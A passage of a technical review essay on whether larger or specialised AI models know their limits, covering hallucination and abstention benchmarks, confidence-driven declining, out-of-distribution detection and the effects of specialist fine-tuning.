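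Among models with published weights, accuracy clearly rose with parameter count, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B's hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest, put it ahead of larger versions of Kimi K2 on the Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with only 9 billion parameters, also beat some larger models on the index. General capability did not reliably predict low hallucination rates either, since MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a combination of ten other benchmarks but had high rates.

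The best model also depended on the field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science and mathematics. Anyone choosing a model for an expert module should therefore look at results from that expert's field. However, the index combines knowledge with caution, so these results don't show that a model's caution varies by field.

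### A year of new models

OpenAI's models became more accurate over the following months, and at first they also guessed more. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 57%, according to the standings Jackson and colleagues maintain. Its index of 20 implies that it answered about 37% of questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 86%. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a hallucination rate of 92%. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, lowered that rate to 51% and raised accuracy by 4 points.

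The results up to GPT-5.6 Sol look like what the pessimistic view predicts, but a rising hallucination rate doesn't prove that models got worse at recognizing their limits. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and those change as it learns. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 48 wrong, and declines 12. If it then learns the answers to 6 of the questions it declined, its hallucination rate rises from 80% to 89%, although it treats every other question as before. GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrong, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

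The hallucination rates of Google's models changed even more abruptly. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Flash reached 91% in December 2025, even though its accuracy of 54% was among the three highest that Artificial Analysis listed the following March. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was then 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

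Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro, 55% against 56%, but its share of wrong answers was about 16 percentage points lower. Since the two models had nearly equal knowledge, the most likely cause is post-training. This is probably the clearest evidence in the benchmark for the view that training objectives determine whether a model declines questions it cannot answer.

Anthropic's newer model, by contrast, declined slightly fewer questions than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a record accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points as a share of all questions, so the index did not change. These figures describe a system of more than one model, because Anthropic sends requests that its safety checks flag to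 another Claude model.

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google launched in autumn 2026, traded some right answers for caution. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives it a 15% hallucination rate and 51% accuracy, against 51% and 63% for GPT-6 Astra. (Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* puts Astra's rate at 54%, but Artificial Analysis' own figure is 51%.)

The table compares these models on the original questions. The last two columns are calculated from accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the index, and the last column does not account for partial answers.

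| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 91% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 23% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 74% |
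| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 15% | 7% | 87% |

Models' answers have become much more reliable, mainly because Fable 5.1 knows more and Argon declines more questions. Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for a user who can easily check answers. Argon is far safer on questions beyond a model's knowledge, where boundary errors occur.

Argon and Astra both score about 44 on the index. If a wrong answer loses twice as many points as a right answer gains, Argon scores about 36 and Astra about 25. An expert module that answers medical questions should be judged with a penalty of about that size, and probably a larger one.

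Developers' own figures cannot replace an independent test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2% on the day of Astra's launch. OpenAI said its changes to the post gave the best estimates of the model's performance. Neither figure conflicts with the 51% on AA-Omniscience, which is a different measure.

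### A low rate can mean very little

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in the standings kept by Jackson and colleagues, at 1%. It has about a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model. The 1% rate means it answered almost none of the questions it couldn't get right. A model could achieve that through excellent self-knowledge or by declining nearly every question.

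The measure has a further flaw, which one can see by asking what would happen if the model had to answer every question. Let A be the share it would then get right. When it is allowed to decline, it loses a share r of those right answers and withholds a share w of the wrong ones. Leaving out partial answers, its hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = (1 − A)(1 − w) / (1 − A(1 − r))

Withholding more wrong answers (a larger w) lowers the hallucination rate, as it should. But withholding more right answers (a larger r) also lowers it, because each one counts as a failed question and increases the denominator. For example, a model that would answer 60% of questions correctly and withholds half its wrong answers has a hallucination rate of 50% if it withholds no right answers. If it also withholds half its right answers, the rate falls to 29%, although it gives just as many wrong answers.

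The gap between w and r, the shares of wrong and right answers a model withholds, shows how well it recognizes its limits. A model that declines at random has equal values for both, and one that knows its limits perfectly has a w of 1 and an r of 0. To measure them, researchers need to ask the same questions twice, once with declining allowed and once without. Kalai and colleagues came close to this in their SimpleQA experiment when they told GPT-5-mini to guess. By default, the model had declined selectively, withholding about 73% of the answers it got wrong when guessing and about 27% of those it got right.

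AA-Omniscience tests a model on each question only once and allows it to decline, so it can't measure these two shares. Argon gave 12 points fewer right answers than Astra and about 12 points fewer wrong ones. Argon may have been able to answer just as many questions correctly but declined many of them, or it may have been able to answer fewer. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro is more informative because their accuracy was nearly equal, so the newer model can't have lost many right answers by declining unless it was able to answer considerably more questions correctly than the older one.

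### The standings on new questions

Argon's later rate of 4% comes from a different set of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Scores on the original questions aren't perfectly comparable over time either, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grading models in August 2026, though this changed most models' combined scores by less than a point.

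Argon's fall from 15% to 4% therefore isn't evidence that it improved. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives these standings for the start of November 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra:

- Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.
- Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.
- Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, the new name for the index, at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Fable 5.1 had 46.

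Fable 5.1's net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, so its hallucination rate was still around 69%. Carbon must have been right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. Argon, the most cautious model, gave few wrong answers but was not in the top three on net score, so it can't have been right on more than about 49%. That is at least 19 points below Fable 5.1, the most accurate model. Carbon was only about 9 points less accurate than Fable 5.1 and gave about a quarter as many wrong answers.

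Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate. This is incorrect, because Argon, another Google model, had a lower hallucination rate on the benchmark. Carbon had the highest net score, which is more useful for most purposes than having the lowest hallucination rate.

These models also had a stronger incentive to be cautious than those Kalai and colleagues described in 2025. Artificial Analysis ranks models by a combined index, to which AA-Omniscience now contributes up to 15 of 100 points:

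contribution = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

Under this formula, how confident a model must be for one more answer to raise its score depends on how many questions it already gets right and wrong. Haiku, with 16% right and 22% wrong on the original set, gains from an extra answer if its chance of being right is above about 41%. Astra, with 63% right and 19% wrong, needs a chance above about 82%. A developer who wants a very capable model to rank well therefore has a reason to teach it to decline. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although the prompt doesn't tell the model about the formula.

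The drawback is that developers may train for the test. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report that two people suspected Google had tuned Argon to do well on benchmarks at the expense of the product. There is no sign that models had learned the published questions, since scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. But this doesn't rule out that models learned to be cautious only on short factual questions that come with an invitation to decline.

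### Questions that nobody could answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer that some expert knows. Other researchers have tested whether models notice when a question has no answer, or can't be answered without more information. The misdirected question about a net under load lacks that information, so the best response from a computing expert may be to ask which sort of net the user means.

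Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built the broadest such test, *AbstentionBench*, from 20 collections of questions. Some questions have unknown answers, false premises or missing details, while others have answers that depend on opinion or are out of date. Among the 20 models tested, larger models were little better at abstaining. A carefully written prompt made models abstain more, but they still answered some questions they should have declined.

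Training models to reason at length lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning most heavily. A plausible explanation is that reasoning training rewards a model for reaching an answer, and nearly all the problems it practises on have one. A model that has learned to keep working until it gets a result will tend to supply a missing number itself. This supports Mars's claim that more thought can strengthen a mistaken answer, but for a different reason from the one Mars gives. If so, the fault lies in the choice of practice problems, which developers can change.

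Later results show that a reasoning model can also be cautious, at least on factual questions. A reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in April 2026, at 17%. This is consistent with AbstentionBench's findings, since a model may learn to decline to answer when it can't recall a date without learning to do so when a problem leaves out a quantity.

The gap between people and models is especially wide when the question concerns a physical place. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about indoor scenes, including questions about absent objects and questions that could refer to several objects. The best model declined about 43% of the questions it should have declined, and people declined about 91%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size did not predict which family would do better.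 Plaut and colleagues' results on confidence showed a similar pattern.

Comparisons within a model family are more relevant to a developer who plans to replace a small expert module with a larger one trained the same way. They give some reason to expect the larger module to be better at declining questions it cannot answer, but no reason to expect a large model from one developer to be more cautious than a small one from another.

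### Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

A model could accurately rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct and still attempt questions it cannot answer, if it doesn't use that ranking to decide when to answer. The ranking would then improve as models became more capable, but the number of boundary errors would stay the same.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models Use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran et al., 2026) found that models' confidence drives whether they decline a question. The researchers first measured models' confidence on questions they could not decline. When the models got the same questions again with the option to decline, their earlier confidence was a much better predictor of which ones they declined than other features of the questions were. Some third factor, such as difficulty, could have caused both the low confidence and the declining,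 so the researchers also altered the models' internal activity to raise or lower confidence. Models declined less often when their confidence was raised and more often when it was lowered. They could also become more or less cautious when told what level of confidence to require.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a much gloomier result from a test called RiskEval. The researchers told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and varied this penalty, but the models hardly responded to it. They almost never declined, even when the penalty was so large that declining most questions would have been the best policy. At a penalty of 9 points, for example, Kalai and colleagues' rule calls for 90% confidence before answering. A model that is right 60% of the time and answers everything would lose an average of 3 points per question at that penalty,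 while declining every question would score zero.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kumaran and colleagues gave models a confidence threshold, whereas RiskEval gave them a penalty and left them to work out the threshold. The studies also used different measures of confidence. RiskEval used stated confidence, which is often a poor guide to whether an answer is right, so a model that ignores it may lose little useful information. A model can have a usable internal confidence signal and tend to decline when that signal is low, yet be unable to adjust its threshold to suit the stakes.

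The models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiments fall between the two, since they declined more questions as the penalty for errors rose, but still too few. An overconfident model would also decline too few questions even if it followed the rule exactly, because a model with 95% confidence in its answer will give it at a penalty of 9, whether or not that confidence is justified.

This makes it risky to put the stakes in an expert module's prompt and rely on the model to adjust. The developer can instead state the required confidence directly or, as Plaut and colleagues did, discard answers whose token probability falls below a cut-off. Discarding answers works even with an expert that never declines a question, provided that the developer can access the token probabilities and the cut-off also works for misdirected inputs.

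## Do stronger models detect inputs that only resemble their domain?

Larger image models have become much better at telling near-domain inputs from familiar ones, but they still miss many. Results for language models are mixed, and few tests resemble asking a computing expert model about a fishing net.

Most of these tests use a detector that researchers attach to the model, rather than the model itself, to identify unfamiliar inputs. The detector scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold.

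### How a detector scores an input

The simplest score is the highest probability that an image classifier gives to any of its classes. The detector treats a low value as a sign that the image belongs to none of them. Barkley and colleagues' distance score instead compares the model's internal representation of an input with the average and covariance of its representations of familiar inputs. Many image detectors store a separate average for each class and measure the distance to the nearest one, so they need labelled examples.

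AUROC here measures how well the score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, not right answers above wrong ones. A developer must also pick a threshold to use the detector. Researchers often choose the one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepts.

Near-domain inputs are harder to detect than far-domain ones. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) shows this with a standard example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which is a collection of small images in 100 categories such as mammals, flowers and household devices. Photographs of house numbers are far-domain inputs for this classifier, and the best detectors at the time had an AUROC of about 0.99 on them. Images from CIFAR-10, whose ten categories include cats, dogs and trucks, are near-domain inputs, and the best AUROC on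 them was about 0.85.

### Better classifiers made better detectors

Fort and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96 with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection, and then trained on CIFAR-100. The researchers scored about 0.96 on the same task themselves, though they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 categories. On a near-domain task with genetic sequences, a pretrained transformer raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77.

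Accuracy alone didn't explain the improvement. A vision transformer that classified 91.0% of CIFAR-100 images correctly had a detection AUROC of 0.955, while a large model of an older design, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, had 91.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90. Using labels in pretraining also mattered. Of two transformers with about the same accuracy, the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k with labels had an AUROC of 0.93, and the one pretrained without them had an AUROC of 0.89.

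In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found a more general link between accuracy and detection. They trained classifiers on some categories of an image collection and held back the rest as unfamiliar. On small collections, accuracy on the known categories correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting unknown ones. They then tested many kinds of model on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that didn't. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both kinds.

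This is good evidence for the hopeful view, particularly because the link was stronger for near-domain images. Vaze and colleagues also used this link to improve detection. They trained a simple classifier for longer, with more varied images, and it matched or beat specially designed methods on most of the standard tests.

Their result is more convincing than their explanation, which is that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated and so less confident about images from unknown categories. Guo and colleagues had found that calibration worsened as image networks became more accurate. Calibration on known categories also doesn't determine confidence on unknown ones.

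Vaze and colleagues got part of the simple classifier's improvement by using its highest raw score instead of its highest probability. Converting raw scores to probabilities discards any sign that all the options fit badly, as it does in a mixture-of-experts router.

In both studies, some of the "unfamiliar" inputs may not have been unfamiliar to the models. ImageNet-21k surely includes cats, dogs and trucks, so the transformers in Fort and colleagues' tests had probably been trained on them before being tested on them as unfamiliar inputs. Vaze and colleagues note that their vision transformer, which was better at detection than its accuracy would suggest, had been pretrained on some of the "unknown" categories. These tests may still be realistic for an expert module built from a general model, since the general model has also been trained on topics outside the module's domain.

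### Detection without labels or further training

Fort and colleagues' best results required further training on labelled images from the familiar categories. Barkley and colleagues' detectors, which need no labels or further training, did nearly as well with newer models. The table gives the AUROC of the simple distance score for three sizes of DINOv3, a family of vision models.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Small | Base | Large |
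|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers (far) | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 and SSB-hard (near) | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 and NINCO (near) | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

Detection improved with each increase in model size on all three near-domain tests. It fell slightly on house numbers, where even the small model scored close to the maximum.

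The choice of detector also mattered less for larger models. Barkley and colleagues compared the distance score with a more complex detector that measures how typical an input is of its nearest familiar inputs. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between the detectors fell from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one. This suggests that the improvement comes from the models' representations rather than the choice of score.

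The stronger language model also did better on CLINC150, the virtual-assistant requests. The largest Qwen3 model reached an AUROC of 0.90, while BERT, an older model, reached 0.79 with the same distance score and 0.82 with the best method that trained it further.

### Two failures that remain in the largest models

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that larger models detect more, but argue that the approach has a built-in limit. A score based on output probabilities shows whether the model is unsure which of its classes applies, and a distance score shows whether an input's representation is unusual, but neither directly shows whether the input comes from outside the model's field.

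The difference matters because some familiar inputs are ambiguous and some unfamiliar ones are not. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure about them. In Li and colleagues' comparison, output-based scores separated such photographs from images of unknown categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, classifiers gave pictures of striped textures about the same range of confidence as ordinary photographs, although "striped" wasn't one of their categories. Unlike the inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem, these pictures didn't have to be extremely far from the training data.

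Distance scores fail in two ways. First, the representation may not contain the information that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats, and the network's representations of the two overlapped almost completely. The AUROC for detecting dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance.

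In the second kind of failure, the representation contains the right information but also a lot that is irrelevant, and the detector can't separate the two. On four ImageNet models, Li and colleagues improved the distance score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in the representation. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best directions for one unfamiliar set were poor for others.

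They tested in two ways whether scale removes these failures. They first compared 54 models, from nine families with six kinds of pretraining, using the top output probability as the detection score. Detection improved almost in line with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, detection varied much more among equally accurate models, and their pretraining data mattered more. The best models had seen images from the "unfamiliar" collection in pretraining, which greatly improved their detection but barely changed their accuracy.

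In a separate test of 12 models, they measured how much information the models' representations contained about whether an image was unfamiliar. They trained a simple classifier, called an oracle, on representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No detector would have this advantage in practice, so the oracle's errors estimate the errors that no distance score could avoid. Even for the largest model, which was pretrained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC on near-domain images was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every model size.

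Scale clearly helped, but the remaining errors are large enough to matter. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the smallest ResNet also accepted 83% of near-domain images, judged by top probability. The largest model accepted 56% by the same measure, and 45% when judged by its highest raw score.

Examples of unfamiliar inputs can greatly improve detection if they resemble the ones that arrive later. Fort and colleagues raised their AUROC from 0.96 to 0.987 by giving the detector one image from each CIFAR-10 category, and to 0.995 with ten per category. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", then tested it on categories missing from the examples. It correctly put bottles and cans under "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The examples therefore failed to help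 with near-domain inputs, where an expert module would need them most.

### How a better model of the field can detect less

A model can also get better at describing its own field while getting worse at detecting what lies outside it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers as inputs. Familiar inputs are spread around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that wrongly places the familiar inputs around a huge negative number flags the highest numbers and has an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible.

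The perfect model does worse because it has no information about where unfamiliar inputs lie. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x comes from outside the field are:

P(out | x) / P(in | x) = [p(x | out) / p(x | in)] × [P(out) / P(in)]

Learning to predict text in a field teaches a language expert only p(x | in), the probability of a text given that it comes from that field. An expert that predicts such text more accurately therefore won't necessarily be better at recognising text from elsewhere. Li and colleagues found the same effect in real image representations, where a deliberately worse description of the familiar images detected unfamiliar ones better.

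More data from the field can weaken another common warning sign, disagreement between different versions of a model. One can split the uncertainty in their combined prediction into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each version + disagreement between versions

Ideally, the versions disagree about inputs they haven't learned about. But training on more examples from the field leaves them less room to differ, and they may come to agree even on inputs from elsewhere. Li and colleagues saw this in a small test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, in which detection got worse as the training data grew.

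*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that a change of training method can also make detection worse. CenterLoss is a training penalty that pulls the representations of each class towards their average, forming tight clusters. In Ray's test on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average detection AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room between classes and distort the covariance that the distance score relies on.

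Training aimed at accuracy could plausibly weaken an expert's recognition of its limits in this way, but the evidence is thin. The comparison used one training run of each version of a small network. Over five runs, the average AUROC of the CenterLoss version had a standard deviation of 0.0085, not much less than the difference of 0.012 between the two versions. Ray also removed categories that resembled the familiar ones, such as bears and foxes, so the study provides little evidence about near-domain inputs.

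Ray's comparison included a small mixture of five experts, with the router's weights as the warning signal. An input counted as suspicious if no expert got a large weight. This signal's average AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.87 for the top output probability of an ordinary network. This fits the earlier point that router weights can't show when no expert suits an input.

### From images to questions

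When an expert is built from a general language model, the original model can approximate the missing p(x | out), the probability of an input given that it is outside the expert's domain, because it was trained on many kinds of text. A standalone image classifier has no such model to use. A detector can compare a question's probability under the expert and under the original model, and flag the question if specialist training has not made it more probable.

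*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) compares this ratio with its own method on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The method represents each layer's activity using a dictionary of about 16,000 features and keeps the ten strongest. It learns from in-field text which features tend to follow one another from one layer to the next, and flags inputs that produce unusual sequences. The ratio's AUROC on far-domain text was above 0.99 with both models. The table gives the near-domain results, with the four news tests averaged.

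| Near-domain test | Ratio, 2 billion | Ratio, 9 billion | Features, 2 billion | Features, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Assistant requests (ROSTD) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The larger model did worse in six of the eight comparisons. This weakens the case that scale reliably helps, although two models from one family can't establish a trend. The feature method may also have put the larger model at a disadvantage, because it used the same dictionary size for both models. The improvement Barkley and colleagues found with Qwen3 on CLINC150 is still the clearest sign that scale helps in language.

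Some of the apparent failures weren't really mistakes. When business news was the familiar topic, the technology articles that went undetected were mostly about company earnings, such as a report on Intel's profits, and a business expert could have handled those. A detector's score therefore depends partly on how the benchmark separates topics, which may not match the limits of an expert's competence.

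Li and colleagues' one language test has the same problem. They used BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs. The threshold also accepted 96% of pairs based on image captions. But those pairs required the same kind of judgment as BART's training pairs, so BART may have answered many of them correctly.

Recognising an unfamiliar question is also different from recognising a wrong answer. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapted two of these detectors to language models by treating each choice of the next token as a classification. One measures how much the model's representation would have to change before a different token ranked first. On commonsense questions, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.69 with a small Llama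 model, compared with 0.63 for perplexity, which is better but still a weak signal. It would probably miss an expert model that confidently answers a fishing question as though it were about computers, because few of the token choices would be close.

The image tests may overstate how hard it is to detect inputs that share only vocabulary with a model's domain. A fox looks like a dog and is related to one, whereas a fishing net and a computer network have little in common beyond a word. A language model that represents words in context could separate the two meanings more easily, provided the question contains a clue. In a small example from *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a classifier sorted CLINC150 requests using written descriptions of each category, with "Out of scope" as one option. The benchmark labels three requests about a lost school report card as being about a lost bank card. The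 classifier marked them as out of scope, which was the better answer.

That classifier flagged 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and wrongly flagged 96 of the 4,500 others. Treating its flags as scores gives an AUROC of about 0.93, slightly above the 0.90 that Barkley and colleagues got from Qwen3. Telling a model in words what an expert covers may therefore work at least as well as measuring distances. But when out-of-scope inputs are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 10 of every 1,000 inputs were out of scope, a detector with these error rates would catch about 9 of them and turn away about 21 inputs that the expert could have answered.

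CLINC150 only partly tests the effect of shared vocabulary, because its out-of-scope requests vary in how closely they resemble the supported ones. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) built two harder collections of unsupported requests from the assistant's general field. The pretrained models of the time did poorly on them, and the researchers examined overlapping keywords as a possible reason. This is probably the closest existing test, but an unsupported banking request is still about banking, whereas the fishing question is about a different subject and only shares the computing expert's vocabulary. No benchmark seems to test experts of several sizes directly on questions like that.

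## Does specialising a model weaken its sense of its limits?

A developer can make an expert module more capable by making it larger or by training it further in its own field. Most of the evidence so far compares large general models with small ones, so it concerns size. But Mars is mainly concerned with narrowness, and predicts that competence in one field worsens judgment in a neighbouring one. Researchers can test this in people by comparing experts with novices, and in models by comparing a specialist with the general model it came from.

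### A cat-and-fox expert and a picture of a dog

Kim and Choi (2021), in *Pool of Experts*, gave an early direct demonstration with image classifiers. They wanted to split a large general classifier into small experts that a system could combine on request. On CIFAR-100, each expert covered five related categories out of 100 and had about 60,000 parameters, roughly 1/150 as many as the general model.

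Two of Kim and Choi's training methods used only images from the expert's own categories. One trained the model from scratch, and the other copied the early layers of a general model, kept them fixed and trained only the last block. They then tested a vehicle expert on images from the other 95 categories, so every answer it could give was wrong. With both methods, the expert's most common confidence level on these images was above 90%.

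They illustrate the problem with the example of an expert that is trained to tell cats from foxes and then receives a picture of a dog. Every training picture was definitely a cat or a fox, so the expert reduced its loss by pushing the two scores apart. It never saw a picture for which a large gap would have been a mistake. If the dog looks slightly more like a fox than a cat, the expert may therefore be nearly certain that it is a fox.

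Their remedy was to train each expert to imitate the general model on all the training images, including the dogs. If t holds the general model's raw scores for the expert's own categories, and s holds the expert's scores, the main part of the loss is:

loss = KL( softmax(t/T) ‖ softmax(s/T) )

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, T is a constant that controls how even they are, and KL measures how far the expert's probabilities are from the general model's. Suppose the general model scores a picture at 9 for dog, 2 for fox and 1.8 for cat. Removing the dog score and setting T to 1 gives a target of 55% fox and 45% cat, so the expert learns not to favour either strongly.

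With this training, the vehicle expert's most common confidence on other categories fell to between 30% and 40%, where 20% is the lowest possible with five options. The experts also became more accurate in their own categories, averaging 82.4% compared with 78.3% for those with fixed early layers.

However, the method changed two things at once. The experts learned from the general model's outputs, and they also saw images from outside their field. The outside images were probably essential, since outputs for cats and foxes alone contain little information about dogs. The test images also came from the same 95 categories as the outside training images, so the experts were not tested on any new categories.

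The expert could still learn to be overconfident on inputs close to its domain. If the general model scores a fox-like dog at 4 for fox and 1 for cat, the training target is 95% fox, and the expert learns to be confident that the dog is a fox. Kim and Choi's results combine all 95 categories, so they don't show how often this happened.

The most relevant result for language models may be that the experts with fixed early layers were still overconfident, even though their general features were intact. A specialist can apparently become overconfident while keeping the information it would need to avoid this.

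### When specialist training damages general features

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, usually changes more than the last block. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared training all of an image model with training only its last layer. They used ten tests that included images from the same categories as the training images but different in, for example, style. Training the whole model gave higher average accuracy than training only the last layer on familiar kinds of image (85% against 83%), but lower accuracy on the changed images (59% against 66%).

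A small example shows why. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and a model computes:

output = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The general model has already learned the right features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, but its final weight v starts at 0.5. If training changes only v, it rises to 1 and the model is correct on all inputs. If training changes all the weights, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1, at about 0.83 and 1.20. But b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always zero in the specialist's training data. The specialist is then correct on inputs like those it was trained on, but when x₂ isn't zero, the model multiplies it by 0.83 instead of 1, an error of 17%.

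Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this for simple two-layer networks. They also found that training the last layer first and then the whole model reduces the damage and takes little extra computation. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 points on changed ones. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always do this damage, though. It did better on changed images than training the last layer alone when the change was small or the original features were poor.

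The study measured accuracy but not confidence. Still, a specialist that gets worse outside its field can handle fewer inputs, so it will more often fail to notice when an input is beyond its ability, unless it also gets better at recognising such inputs.

### Medical models on medical questions

Among language models, the most useful comparisons come from medicine. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one task, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and the specialist 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, they had to judge whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. The general model scored 58.8% and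 the specialist 53.1%, while guessing would score 50%.

The specialist was also more overconfident on both tasks. On the second, it got 368 words wrong that the general model got right, and 367 of them were ordinary words, such as "tablet" and "addiction", that it mislabelled as jargon. Of the 197 words that only the general model got wrong, 196 were jargon that it mislabelled as ordinary words.

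This resembles the first step of Mars's argument, in which familiar surroundings lead an expert to treat something as part of its field. As a human parallel, Mars cites surgeons and internists who saw identical cases and leaned towards their own specialties' treatments. But a model that calls "tablet" jargon may be wrong only about which words laypeople know, not about what "tablet" means.

Keng and Sun traced part of the bias to a few components that both models share. One of these helped pick the right definitions in the first task but made the specialist more likely to call ordinary words jargon in the second. Adjusting how much each component contributed to the answer raised the specialist's score on the second task to 56.1%. The medical training seems to have strengthened existing components more than it created new ones, although the method measures only each component's direct effect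 on the output.

The comparison covers one pair of models, and UltraMedical's particular data and training method could explain the result as easily as its medical focus. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version but couldn't make one good enough to test.

Other comparisons are less closely matched. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a medical model that answers questions about images had a calibration error of 44%, compared with 28% for a general model of the same size, but the two were built on different base models. The medical model's AUROC was 0.49, so its confidence was no use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

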